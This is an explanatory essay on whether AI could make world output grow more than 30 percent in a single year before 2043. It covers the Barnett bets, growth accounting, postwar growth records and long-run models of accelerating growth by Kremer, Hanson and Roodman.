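# Could advanced AI raise gross world product by more than 30 percent in a single year before 2043?

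## What counts as a 30 percent year, and the growth theory needed to judge it

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the goods and services that the world produces in a year. Real GWP is adjusted for price changes, so it rises only when the world produces more or better goods and services. It has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, according to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). Some economists and AI researchers think that AI able to do most human work could raise that rate about tenfold. Others expect a much smaller effect, or expect one that large to come much later. People on both sides made two bets in 2023 that define the question precisely as whether real GWP in any year before 2043 will exceed its previous yearly peak by more than 30 percent.

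### The terms of the bets

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, took the side of fast growth in both bets. He first bet against Ted Sanders, who a few weeks earlier had published *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) with Ari Allyn-Feuer. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches skilled people at all mental work.) He then bet against the economist Bryan Caplan, who published the terms of both bets in *Explosive Growth Bet*.

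Barnett wins the Sanders bet if, by 1 January 2043, either real GWP or world primary energy consumption in any single year exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak. Primary energy is the energy in natural sources such as coal, oil, gas, wind and sunlight before people convert it into electricity or motion. If Barnett wins, Sanders pays him the market value of $4,000 worth of VOO, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, bought at the closing price of 1 July 2023. Otherwise, Barnett pays Sanders the value of $1,000 worth.

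The bet with Caplan drops the energy condition and halves the stakes, to $2,000 against $500 in S&P 500 shares, valued at the closing price of 27 July 2023. The bet is void if either man dies before the outcome. Caplan says they staked shares because $2,000 in cash will be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett is right.

The energy condition makes the Sanders bet easier for Barnett to win. Statisticians measure energy in physical units, so a surge that price statistics missed could still meet the condition. Barnett could also win in a year when output grew far less than 30 percent, for instance if data centres used a great deal of power but earned little. The two bets share only the GWP condition, which defines a 30 percent year as one in which real GWP is more than 130 percent of the highest level in any earlier year. The parties disagree about AI, but neither condition mentions it, so Barnett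 would also win if something else caused the jump.

Barnett also posted the question on Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, under the title *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*. Under his criteria, for example, if the highest GWP up to 2025 is $100 trillion, GWP in 2026 has to exceed $130 trillion after adjustment for inflation. He names the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations as the main sources of data. Such institutions add up national outputs either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which values each country's output by what money buys there. PPP gives poorer countries more weight, so the two totals can grow at different rates in the same year.

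Measuring growth against the previous peak, instead of the year before, excludes recoveries. Suppose a disaster cut GWP from 100 to 75 and the economy returned to 100 a year later. Output would have risen by a third, but the world would be no richer than before the disaster. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use the same 130 percent test for the same reason in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. The rule also requires faster growth after a slump, since output that had fallen to 75 would have to grow by more than 73 percent in one year to pass 130.

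A newer bet, made in August 2026, has a similar rule. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen on whether real gross domestic product (GDP, the national counterpart of GWP) per head in the United States will rise by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. Under their terms, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), each quarter is compared with the highest quarter on record up to a year earlier, so a rebound like the one after Covid would not count. The threshold is half as high as Barnett's and concerns one rich country, so the fast-growth side could win this bet without the world coming near a 30 percent year.

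The deadline of 1 January 2043 makes 2042 the last full year that can qualify. Metaculus' forecasting question *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) closes on 31 December 2042. A surge would have to begin well before the deadline, because GWP is a total over twelve months. Suppose output grows at 3 percent a year until the end of 2041 and at an annual pace of 30 percent from then on. The total for 2042 would exceed the total for 2041 by only about 16 percent, because output would not reach the higher level until December. To qualify, a surge at a steady pace just above 30 percent would have to be under way by the beginning of 2041, and one that began in January 2042 would need a pace of more than 60 percent.

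### One fast year and other kinds of growth

The time an economy needs to double, at a growth rate g, is

years to double = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

Gross world product would double in about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3) at 30 percent annual growth, and in about 23 years (ln 2 / ln 1.03) at 3 percent. One year of 30 percent growth therefore equals almost nine years of growth at 3 percent. To illustrate this pace, Davidson uses the electrification of Britain and the United States, which lasted from about 1880 to 1950. At ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years.

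Davidson uses "explosive growth" for a world economy that grows by 30 percent each year. Predicting a single such year is a weaker claim. Growth could surge once and then fall back if machines quickly took over a large block of work and no similar block remained. Erdil and Besiroglu include such a surge, possibly temporary, among their three arguments for explosive growth, and Barnett would win both bets if one occurred. The table compares some possible ten-year paths for an economy that starts with an output of 100.

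| Path | Largest rise in any one year | Output after ten years | 30 percent year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent every year | 3% | 134 | No |
| 3 percent a year, plus an extra 30 percent spread evenly over the decade | 5.7% | 175 | No |
| One year of 31 percent, nine of 3 percent | 31% | 171 | Yes |
| 31 percent every year | 31% | 1,488 | Yes |

The second and third paths end at almost the same level, but only the third contains a 30 percent year. The difference matters because many forecasts give a gain accumulated over several years. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts some of these into yearly rates. A forecast that AI will add 7 percent to output over ten years amounts to 0.68 percentage points a year, which lifts growth from a trend of 2.07 percent to about 2.7 percent. The same paper models a scenario based on the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's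 predictions, with growth of 15 percent in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028 onwards. From 2028, this scenario adds about 28 percentage points to yearly growth, more than forty times as much as the first forecast.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios for the United States. In the most extreme, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. This scenario does not meet Barnett's threshold, because the gain builds up over several years and annual growth reaches 15 percent.

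Caplan has another bet, about the level of output, with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy. According to *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins if real GWP in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Growth of 7.2 percent a year for twenty years would quadruple output without a single 30 percent year. One year of 31 percent growth and nineteen ordinary years would multiply it by only 2.3. The bet also counts production that official statistics omit.

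Growth can accelerate for a long time while remaining slow. In hyperbolic growth the growth rate itself rises as output rises. The usual equation is

dY/dt = a × Y^c, with c greater than 1,

where Y is output and a is a constant. The growth rate is then a × Y^(c−1), and output reaches infinity after 1 / ((c − 1) × g₀) years, where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. Take c = 1.5 and a starting rate of 3 percent. Infinity lies 67 years off. After 16 years the growth rate is still just under 4 percent, after 30 years it is 5.5 percent, and it needs 60 years to reach 30 percent. An economy could follow this curve exactly from 2026 to 2042 and Barnett would lose.

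No real economy can reach infinity. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of the theory, treats such curves as paths that growth might resemble for a while, until land, energy or some other limit checks it. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates an economy in which automation everywhere proceeds as it has in the computer industry. Incomes in the model become infinite, but only around 2060, well after the 2043 deadline. If AI instead continues the broader historical pattern of automation, growth in the model reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075.

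### Labour, capital and productivity

Economists describe production with a formula, the production function, that gives the output from any combination of inputs. A common version is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α).

K is capital (machines, buildings, vehicles, computers) and L is labour. A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined. It reflects technology, organisation and everything else that makes the same inputs yield more. The exponent α equals the share of output that goes to capital owners. Trammell and Korinek put this share at about one third across the developed world, with little change over time. Korinek and colleagues use a labour share of 60 percent for the United States today, which leaves 40 percent for capital.

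The exponents add up to one, so the formula has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both labour and capital doubles output if A stays fixed. In their survey, Trammell and Korinek reason that a second earth, with all its workers and equipment, would presumably produce as much as the first. Doubling only one input raises output by less. With α at one third, doubling capital alone raises it by only 26 percent. Davidson gives the example of laptops. The first billion raise production noticeably because they go to the people who can use them best, but after ten billion, another billion add very little because nobody is left to use them.

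Unlike a laptop, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett gives the example of the chain rule in calculus, which one person can apply without taking it from anybody else. If the world had twice as many workers and twice as much equipment, some of the additional people would make discoveries that everyone could use, so output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. New ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which would weaken the effect and might cancel it.

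The type of returns matters most when an economy can make all its own inputs. People can save part of this year's output and turn it into next year's machines, but they cannot turn it into next year's adult workers. So capital grows faster than the labour force, each extra unit of capital adds less output, and lasting growth per head has to come from better technology. If machines could do the work of people, investment would enlarge the workforce as well. Under constant returns, output could then grow at a steady exponential rate that depends on how much people invest and how cheaply they can build the machines. Under increasing returns, it would grow hyperbolically. Erdil and Besiroglu identify the exponent c in the equation above with the degree of returns to scale.

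Growth accounting splits a year's growth among its sources. For small changes the production function implies that

growth of output = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour.

Suppose that in an ordinary year capital grows by 3 percent, labour by 1 percent and TFP by 1 percent, with α at one third. Capital then contributes 1 percentage point to output growth, labour about 0.7 and TFP 1, for a total of about 2.7 percent. Economists measure output, capital and labour more or less directly and calculate TFP as the remainder, so TFP also includes any errors in those measurements.

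The same accounts can be used to estimate what a 30 percent year would require. (For changes this large, one has to multiply the factors in the production function instead of adding percentages.) If labour and TFP each grew by 1 percent, as before, the capital stock would have to grow by 109 percent in a single year. If capital and labour grew at their ordinary pace, TFP would have to rise by 28 percent. If AI systems count as labour, the stock of equipment and the combined workforce of people and machines would each have to grow by 29 percent, with TFP still rising by 1 percent. This third route requires much less capital growth than the first, which explains why so much of the dispute concerns whether machines can replace workers or only assist them.

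### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers use σ percent more of it relative to the other. Bicycle frames and wheels have an elasticity of zero. However cheap frames become, each bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, so a workshop with a thousand frames and two wheels can build only one bicycle. When σ is infinite, the two inputs are interchangeable and buyers take whichever costs less.

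Most of the interesting cases lie in between, and the result depends heavily on the value of σ. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, and machines multiply the output of the first by 100 while the second stays the same. In a standard production function, total output becomes 30 times as large if σ is 2, and 10 times as large if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, total output does not quite double, and it would never more than double even if the first task became free and unlimited. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the slow or costly ones, which economists call weak links, limit total output.

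σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, not how easily a machine can replace a worker within a task. Jones and Tonetti let capital and labour substitute perfectly within each task, as when a combine harvester replaces people threshing by hand, but still set σ across tasks below 1. Korinek and colleagues do the same, with σ at 0.5. Under these assumptions, even if AI completely takes over one task after another, the remaining tasks still limit total output. The limit disappears only under full automation, when machines can do every task in production at lower cost than people.

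The revised version of the survey, Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), puts today's elasticity of substitution between labour and capital as a whole at no more than 1. The central question, in their view, is whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself.

### Who stands where

Barnett expects fast growth because he thinks companies will build and copy AI workers far more quickly than people can raise children. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automated production would raise growth dramatically, but they attach no probability to it. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, Davidson and co-authors stress the feedback that arises when AI helps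 to improve chips, software and research. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that Roodman's model, fitted to long-run data, gives a median date of 2043 for 30 percent growth. Charles Jones accepts that AI could accelerate growth but expects weak links to delay the large gains. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix at once, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Caplan expects many kinds of bottlenecks, especially political ones. Sanders doubts that the technology will exist in time. He and Allyn-Feuer multiply the probabilities of the steps needed by 2043 and get less than 1 percent. People who agree on the mechanism can also disagree by decades on the date. In an Epoch AI discussion outlined in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett's median estimate for when American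 growth will pass 5 percent a year was 2035 to 2040, and Erdil's was 2055 to 2060.

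## Annual growth since 1950 and the case for continued steady growth

People who expect ordinary growth to continue can point out that the world economy has not come close to growing 30 percent in any year since 1950. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publish annual growth rates. Two research databases add levels of output in comparable prices. *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) estimates population and income per person for 169 countries up to 2022, with some figures going back to AD 1. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Penn World Table version 11.0* (2025) covers 185 countries from 1950 to 2023.

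All world totals are partly estimates because they require converting national figures into a common unit. For 1950 to 2001, the OECD's *The World Economy* combines growth in 179 countries, measured in each country's own prices, with purchasing power parity (PPP) converters for 1990. Errors in this procedure can shift a year's estimated growth by a few tenths of a percentage point, which matters little when the threshold is 30 percent.

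### World growth from year to year

Kose, Sugawara and Terrones (2020), in *Global Recessions*, put average growth between 1950 and 2019 at 3.7 percent a year at market rates and 4.0 percent at PPP. The average since 1900 is about 3 percent, lower partly because the period includes two world wars and the Depression. The first five rows of the table come from their data, and the last two follow from those five.

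| World output, 1950–2019 | Market rates | PPP |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Average over the last twenty years | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Growth in 1976, after the oil crisis | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Growth in 2009, after the financial crisis | −1.8% | −0.5% |
| Years with growth below 2.5 percent | 17 | 11 |
| Standard deviation implied by that count | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Distance from the average to 30 percent | 15.5 standard deviations | 17 standard deviations |

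Since 1950, world output has fallen only in 2009 and in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2020) forecast a fall of 5.2 percent for that year, but the actual fall was about 3 percent. In the best years, including 1964, 1973 and 2021, output grew 6 to 7 percent. Most of the growth in 2021 was recovery, and output was only about 3 percent above its previous peak in 2019.

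Growth in recent years has been close to the average. The IMF puts growth at 3.5 percent in 2025 and forecasts 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). The World Bank's figures, listed in TrendForce's *Global* (2026), are 2.86 percent for 2024 and 2.92 percent for 2025. They are lower mainly because the World Bank adds up countries' output at market exchange rates, while the IMF uses purchasing power parity (PPP).

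The standard deviation measures how far a typical year lies from the average. The estimates in the table assume that growth rates follow a bell curve. At market rates, 17 of the 70 years, or 24 percent, had growth below 2.5 percent. A bell curve centred on the average of 3.7 percent has 24 percent of its area below 2.5 percent if its standard deviation is about 1.7 percentage points. Growth of 30 percent is then 15.5 standard deviations above the average, and the chance of reaching it in a given year is less than one in 10^50.

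That probability should not be taken literally, because nearly all of its apparent certainty comes from assuming that annual growth follows a bell curve. Extreme years are evidently more common than a bell curve implies. The fall in 2020 was almost four standard deviations below the average, which on the same curve would happen less than once in 20,000 years. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape, allows a chance of up to 1 in 241 that growth in a given year is at least 15.5 standard deviations above the mean, or up to about 6 percent over sixteen independent years.

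A better reason to dismiss ordinary fluctuations as a route to 30 percent growth is that recessions, recoveries, good harvests and cheap oil change how fully the world uses its existing workers and equipment, and there is never enough unused capacity for output to rise 30 percent above its previous peak. Booms and slumps in different countries also offset each other. Kose and colleagues count 35 of 36 advanced economies in recession in 2009, yet developing East Asia grew by 7.5 percent that year and South Asia by 4.8 percent.

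The standard deviation of past growth describes how growth varies while the process that generates it stays the same, so it is not evidence about what happens when that process changes. Azerbaijan's economy, for example, grew by between 7 and 12 percent in every year from 1998 to 2004, according to World Bank data that the GitHub user bumbeishvili posted. The average was 10 percent and the standard deviation was 1.3 percentage points. Then oil and gas from new fields in the Caspian Sea began to flow, and the economy grew by 26 percent in 2005 and 34.5 percent in 2006. The 2006 figure is about 19 standard deviations above the earlier average. A forecaster who relied only on the earlier growth rates would have called such a boom impossible, though anyone who knew about the fields and the pipeline would have expected one.

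### The fastest national growth

Individual countries have recorded many years of growth above 10 percent and a few above 30 percent. The table applies the previous-peak test from the bets to the best-known cases and to two others from the World Bank's figures.

| Country and year | Growth over the year before | More than 30 percent above the previous peak? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1942 | about 19% | No | War production |
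| China, 2007 | 14% | No | Industrialisation |
| Ireland, 2015 | about 25% | No | Companies moved assets there |
| Libya, 2012 | roughly 100% | No | Recovery from civil war |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 1996 | 89% | No | Recovery from war |
| Azerbaijan, 2006 | 34.5% | Yes | Oil and gas |
| Equatorial Guinea, 1997 | about 150% | Yes | Oil |
| Guyana, 2022 | over 60% | Yes | Oil |

The wartime United States is the most instructive of these cases because it was already the world's largest economy. Its output rose by 17 to 19 percent in each year from 1941 to 1943. The government ordered huge quantities of weapons, and factories could hire people left unemployed by the Depression. No American peacetime boom since has come near those rates. In FRED's *Expenditure-side Real GDP at Chained Purchasing Power Parities for United States*, which reproduces the Penn World Table, output grew by 7.6 percent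 in 1955, which put it 7.0 percent above its 1953 peak. So a government that could direct most of the economy and draw on idle labour achieved a little under two thirds of the 30 percent threshold.

East Asia's long booms were slower. *Resilience* puts China's growth at 14 percent in 2007, one of the best years in the fastest sustained expansion of any large country. Developing East Asia as a whole grew by 10.9 percent in 1992, according to Kose and colleagues. These countries could adopt machines and methods that richer countries had already developed, which the world as a whole cannot do.

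Ireland's growth in 2015 was mostly due to accounting. Multinational companies moved patents and other intellectual property to their Irish subsidiaries, and the income from those assets then counted towards Irish GDP. Employment and household incomes rose far less. Moving an asset between countries does not add to world output, so the effect would largely disappear from GWP even if Ireland's growth had exceeded 30 percent.

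The highest growth rates after wars are rebounds. Libya's output fell by half or more in 2011 and roughly doubled in 2012, but was still below its 2010 level. Bosnia's output grew by 89 percent in 1996, which would have put it more than 30 percent above its prewar peak only if the war had cut output by less than 31 percent, and the war had cut it by far more. Some smaller booms were also partly recoveries. The Bahamas grew by 26 percent in 1979, but its output ended only about 17 percent above its earlier peak because it had slumped in the mid-1970s.

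The Gulf states may soon provide new examples. Business Standard reports that the IMF expects the war with Iran to shrink Kuwait's economy by 16.7 percent in 2026 and Qatar's by 15.6 percent. Kuwait would then need 56 percent growth in 2027 to produce a qualifying year. The IMF forecasts that the economies of the Middle East and Central Asia together will contract in 2026 and grow by 6.3 percent in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

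Only the three oil producers pass. All were small economies in which one new industry quickly became larger than the rest of the economy. In Guyana, which has fewer than a million people, foreign companies brought in drilling ships, production vessels, engineers and money, and sold the oil abroad. The world economy has no outside suppliers or customers, so it would have to make equipment worth a third of its output itself while still producing everything else people need.

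The oil producers do show that output can grow by more than 30 percent in a year when a country receives enough new productive equipment relative to the size of its economy. Supporters of the AI case have to explain how the whole world could build equipment on that scale.

### Two percent a year at the frontier

Sceptics also rely on the history of the richest countries, which cannot grow by copying others and so depend on new technology. GDP per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for roughly 150 years, a regularity Charles Jones has often pointed out. Constant growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes. freerangestats.info's *Long term economic growth rates* (2026) uses Maddison Project data to plot countries' income per person against such a line. The American curve dips in the Depression and rises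 above the line in the Second World War, but returns to it afterwards.

Over those 150 years, electricity replaced steam and gaslight, engines replaced horses, and computers took over most calculation and record-keeping. Income per person grew 2 percent a year, rising about twentyfold. Yet none of these technologies raised the growth rate for long. Each took decades to spread, affected only part of the economy at any one time, and arrived as the gains from earlier inventions were running out. On this view, growth would have fallen below 2 percent without new technologies of this importance. AI would then be the next such technology, and the natural forecast would be another few decades of growth at about the same rate.

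Growth since the arrival of the personal computer fits this account well. Kose and colleagues report that output in advanced economies grew by 3.7 percent a year in the expansion of 1983 to 1990, by 2.5 percent from 1992 to 2008 and by 1.9 percent from 2010 to 2019. The internet and the smartphone spread during the two slower periods. The financial crisis and slower population growth explain part of the decline, but the figures show no sign of an acceleration.

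World output grows faster than 2 percent a year because population also grows and because poorer countries catch up. Between 1950 and 2019, world output per person rose by an average of 2.0 percent a year at market rates, and population growth added another 1.7 points. Population growth had slowed to 1.2 percent a year by the 2010s. If output per person keeps growing at its old pace, world output will grow more slowly than it did between 1950 and 2019.

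Official forecasters mostly assume something close to continued steady growth. Statistics Times' *us gdp growth* (2026) lists IMF projections from October 2025 that put American growth at about 2.1 percent in 2026 and 1.8 percent in 2030. A year later the IMF had raised its figure for 2026 to 2.3 percent, partly because of investment in AI. Much longer forecasts have followed the same pattern. For its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, collected 148 scenarios for GWP up to 2100. Average growth ranged from 1.1 to 3.2 percent a year, with a median of 2.3 percent. The modellers were choosing averages for a whole century, so they weren't trying to predict a single exceptional year.

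Economists don't agree on why growth has been so steady, which makes it hard to know how much weight to give the 2 percent record. Jones himself has argued that the steadiness partly reflects inputs that cannot keep rising indefinitely, such as years of schooling and the share of people who work in research. If so, the rate stayed constant because several changing quantities happened to balance, and growth could speed up or slow down. The record is also weaker evidence than one might expect from 150 years of data, because it covers one country during one industrial era.

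The main difficulty with the case for steady growth is that earlier technologies all left most production dependent on people. For example, an electric motor replaced muscle but still needed an operator. The history of these technologies is a good guide to AI if AI also leaves essential work to people, but a poor guide to full automation, which no country has experienced.

### A base rate from the rule of succession

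A base rate is the frequency of an event in comparable past cases. A 30 percent year has never happened, so the simple frequency is zero, but zero would be an overconfident estimate from a limited record. In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such situations. After s occurrences in n trials, the probability of an occurrence in the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

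The rule follows if, before seeing any data, one considers every possible yearly probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. With no occurrences in n years, the chance that the next year is also free of one is (n + 1) / (n + 2). If it is, the chance for the year after is (n + 2) / (n + 3), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied for the sixteen years from 2027 to 2042, all but the first numerator and the last denominator cancel:

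probability of no 30 percent year = (n + 1) / (n + 17)

probability of at least one = 16 / (n + 17).

Using the 75 years since 1950, this gives 16/92, or about 17 percent. The table shows how the result changes with a longer record. The last column uses a different starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to probabilities close to 0 or 1.

| Record | Years without a 30 percent year | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
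|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1950 | 75 | 17% | 9% |
| Since the early industrial age | 200 | 7% | 4% |
| Since the beginnings of farming | 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.08% |

The starting assumption changes the answer by a factor of about two, and the length of the record changes it by more than a hundred. The unit of time hardly matters. If we divide the years since 1950 into five blocks of about sixteen years, the rule gives 1/7, or 14 percent, for the next block.

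The shortest record gives the highest probability because it contains the least evidence. An event with a yearly chance of 1 percent would fail to occur in 75 years almost half the time, so its absence since 1950 is only weak evidence against a chance of that size. A sceptic who argues that only the postwar figures are relevant, because the modern economy is unlike anything before it, therefore ends up with the highest estimate. The lowest estimate depends on counting thousands of years in which people farmed by hand and no technology could have raised output by 30 percent in a year, and those years are weak evidence about a century with computers and robots.

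The choice of record, or reference class, therefore depends on a judgement about which past years resemble 2027 to 2042, which is the matter in dispute. The rule also uses no information about AI, so its 17 percent is a starting point that evidence about the technology could move a long way up or down.

The result also depends on what counts as an event. One could count lasting accelerations of world growth instead of single years above 30 percent, and at least one such acceleration has occurred. HumanProgress estimates that growth between 1500 and 1820 was only about 0.3 percent a year, less than a tenth of the average since 1950.

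## Ten thousand years of growth and the case for another acceleration

The record since 1950 covers a very small part of economic history. Over the past twelve thousand years, growth has risen to unprecedented rates several times, so some researchers regard acceleration as normal and steady growth as the exception. The table shows average growth in the estimates of world output from David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy.

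| Period | Average growth of world output per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.005% |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 0.07% |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% |

Growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC and 0.3 percent around 1400, and it has averaged more than 3 percent since 1950. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about 550. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this record to answer the objection that 30 percent growth is too far outside past experience. An observer in 1750 who knew of no growth above 0.3 percent could have wrongly ruled out 3 percent for the same reason.

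### More people, more ideas

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues noticed that two thousand years of world population data fitted a hyperbola. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke (Roodman, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, 2020). Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

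The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the hyperbola in 1993. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and in a poor world higher output keeps more people alive. A few lines of algebra show why this feedback makes growth accelerate. Let P be population and A the level of technology. Land is fixed, so extra workers add less and less, and output is

Y = A × P^β, with β below 1.

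Population rises until output per head falls to the subsistence level, m. Setting Y / P equal to m gives

P = (A / m)^(1/(1−β)).

Population therefore grows 1/(1−β) times as fast as technology. Now suppose that each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, and that everyone can use it. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, g × P, and so

dP/dt = k × P², where k = g / (1 − β).

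This is the equation for hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2. Every time the population doubles, its growth rate doubles, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next two take 500 and 250, and the population becomes infinite after 2,000 years. Output per head stays at subsistence, so total output follows the same curve.

Kremer fitted an equation of this kind to population estimates that run from a million years ago to 1960. He found that the growth rate rose with population to the power of 1.22, slightly more than in proportion. He also compared five regions that had no contact with each other after about 10,000 BC: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their ranking by technology was the same as their ranking by initial population, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. However, Davidson notes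 that Eurasia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming, which could explain some of its lead.

### Hanson's growth modes

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson instead modelled two million years of world output as a sum of exponential curves, each with its own constant growth rate. The slowest curve accounts for most output at first, until a faster one that started from almost nothing overtakes it. Hanson treats hunting, farming and industry as separate "growth modes", with the growth rate changing little between transitions.

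Hanson then assumed that the next transition would resemble earlier ones in its timing and how much it multiplied the growth rate. If so, it should arrive by 2100, and world output would then double every two weeks or less. In the present mode, output doubles about every six years once the mode is fully established, so growth would become more than 150 times as fast. Any transition even roughly like this would settle the bets in Barnett's favour within months. But the forecast rests on two or three earlier transitions, and the present mode already fits the pattern badly. Doubling every six years means growing 12 percent a year, but world growth has been slower since 1973 than in the two decades before.

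### Roodman's model

Roodman wanted a model that included chance, since plagues, wars and lucky inventions have all shifted the course of growth. His equation for the change in world output Y over a very short time is

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW.

The first term represents the output people reinvest to raise future output, and s measures how much they invest and how well it works. B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is positive. The second term, with δ below zero, represents depreciation. The last term adds random shocks, where W is a random walk and σ sets the size of its steps. A shock changes Y and therefore all later growth, so an early plague could delay industrialization by centuries.

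Roodman relied mainly on a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for population before 1500, and on the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison for income per head. His data for 10,000 BC show 4 million people living on $400 a year each in 1990 prices, or $1.6 billion in total. Maddison gives few figures for income before 1500, so Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income per head rose and fell with population. He gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. His preferred version uses 35 observations between 10,000 BC and 2019, at ten-year intervals after 1950.

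The best estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value the growth rate doubles each time output becomes about 3.5 times as large. Roodman ran 10,000 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, and actual output stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. In his simulations forward from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about one in 10^69. Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, but he reads the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could either grow explosively, most plausibly through AI, or collapse.

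Davidson used the fitted model to estimate the first year with growth above 30 percent. The median was 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065. Taken literally, the model gives Barnett almost even odds of winning, even though it uses no information about AI.

The model has already overpredicted growth, though. Given the size of the world economy in 2019, the fitted reinvestment term implies growth of about 7 percent a year. Actual growth was about 3 percent and has stayed close to that since, apart from the pandemic and the recovery. In the fitted equation, growth reaches 30 percent only when output is roughly ten times its 2019 level. At 3 percent a year, output in 2042 would be only twice its 2019 level. The early date depends on a rapid acceleration in the 2020s that has not happened.

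Roodman tested for such failures by refitting the model at each date to earlier observations only and comparing its forecast with what followed. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecast, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The model therefore underestimated the industrial revolution three times in a row. Since 1990 it has overestimated output, which Davidson places between the 20th and 30th percentiles in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019. If the errors were independent, four results in a row below the 30th percentile would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

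The model starts to fail earlier in the richest countries. Roodman also fitted it to income per head in France, which he used to represent the technological frontier because its records are unusually long. Every observation after 1870 fell below the median forecast, most between the 20th and 35th percentiles. This slowdown didn't show up in world output for decades because the world population was growing quickly and poorer countries were catching up.

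### Why growth stopped accelerating

Davidson attributes this to the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones as countries grow richer, which began in the leading economies around 1880. Before then, extra output allowed more children to survive, and some of them had new ideas. Afterwards, extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population. Worldwide fertility fell from 5.0 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.5 in 2015–2020.

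Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if higher output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable, and so is technology, since richer societies can pay for more research. Labour was accumulable until the transition. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* gives an example in which every input is accumulable. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation it adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The economy can then add four units to each input, which brings each to six and output to 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If labour stops responding to output, the feedback weakens, and under realistic assumptions growth no longer accelerates.

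The timing fits this explanation reasonably well. Growth of income per head in the leading economies stopped accelerating around 1900, soon after their birth rates began to fall, and world growth peaked around the time that world population growth did. Another possible explanation is that new ideas became harder to find, but Davidson concludes that this was probably not the decisive change. In the growth models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had kept responding to output, even though research was getting harder. Without that response, the acceleration would have ended even if research had stayed much easier.

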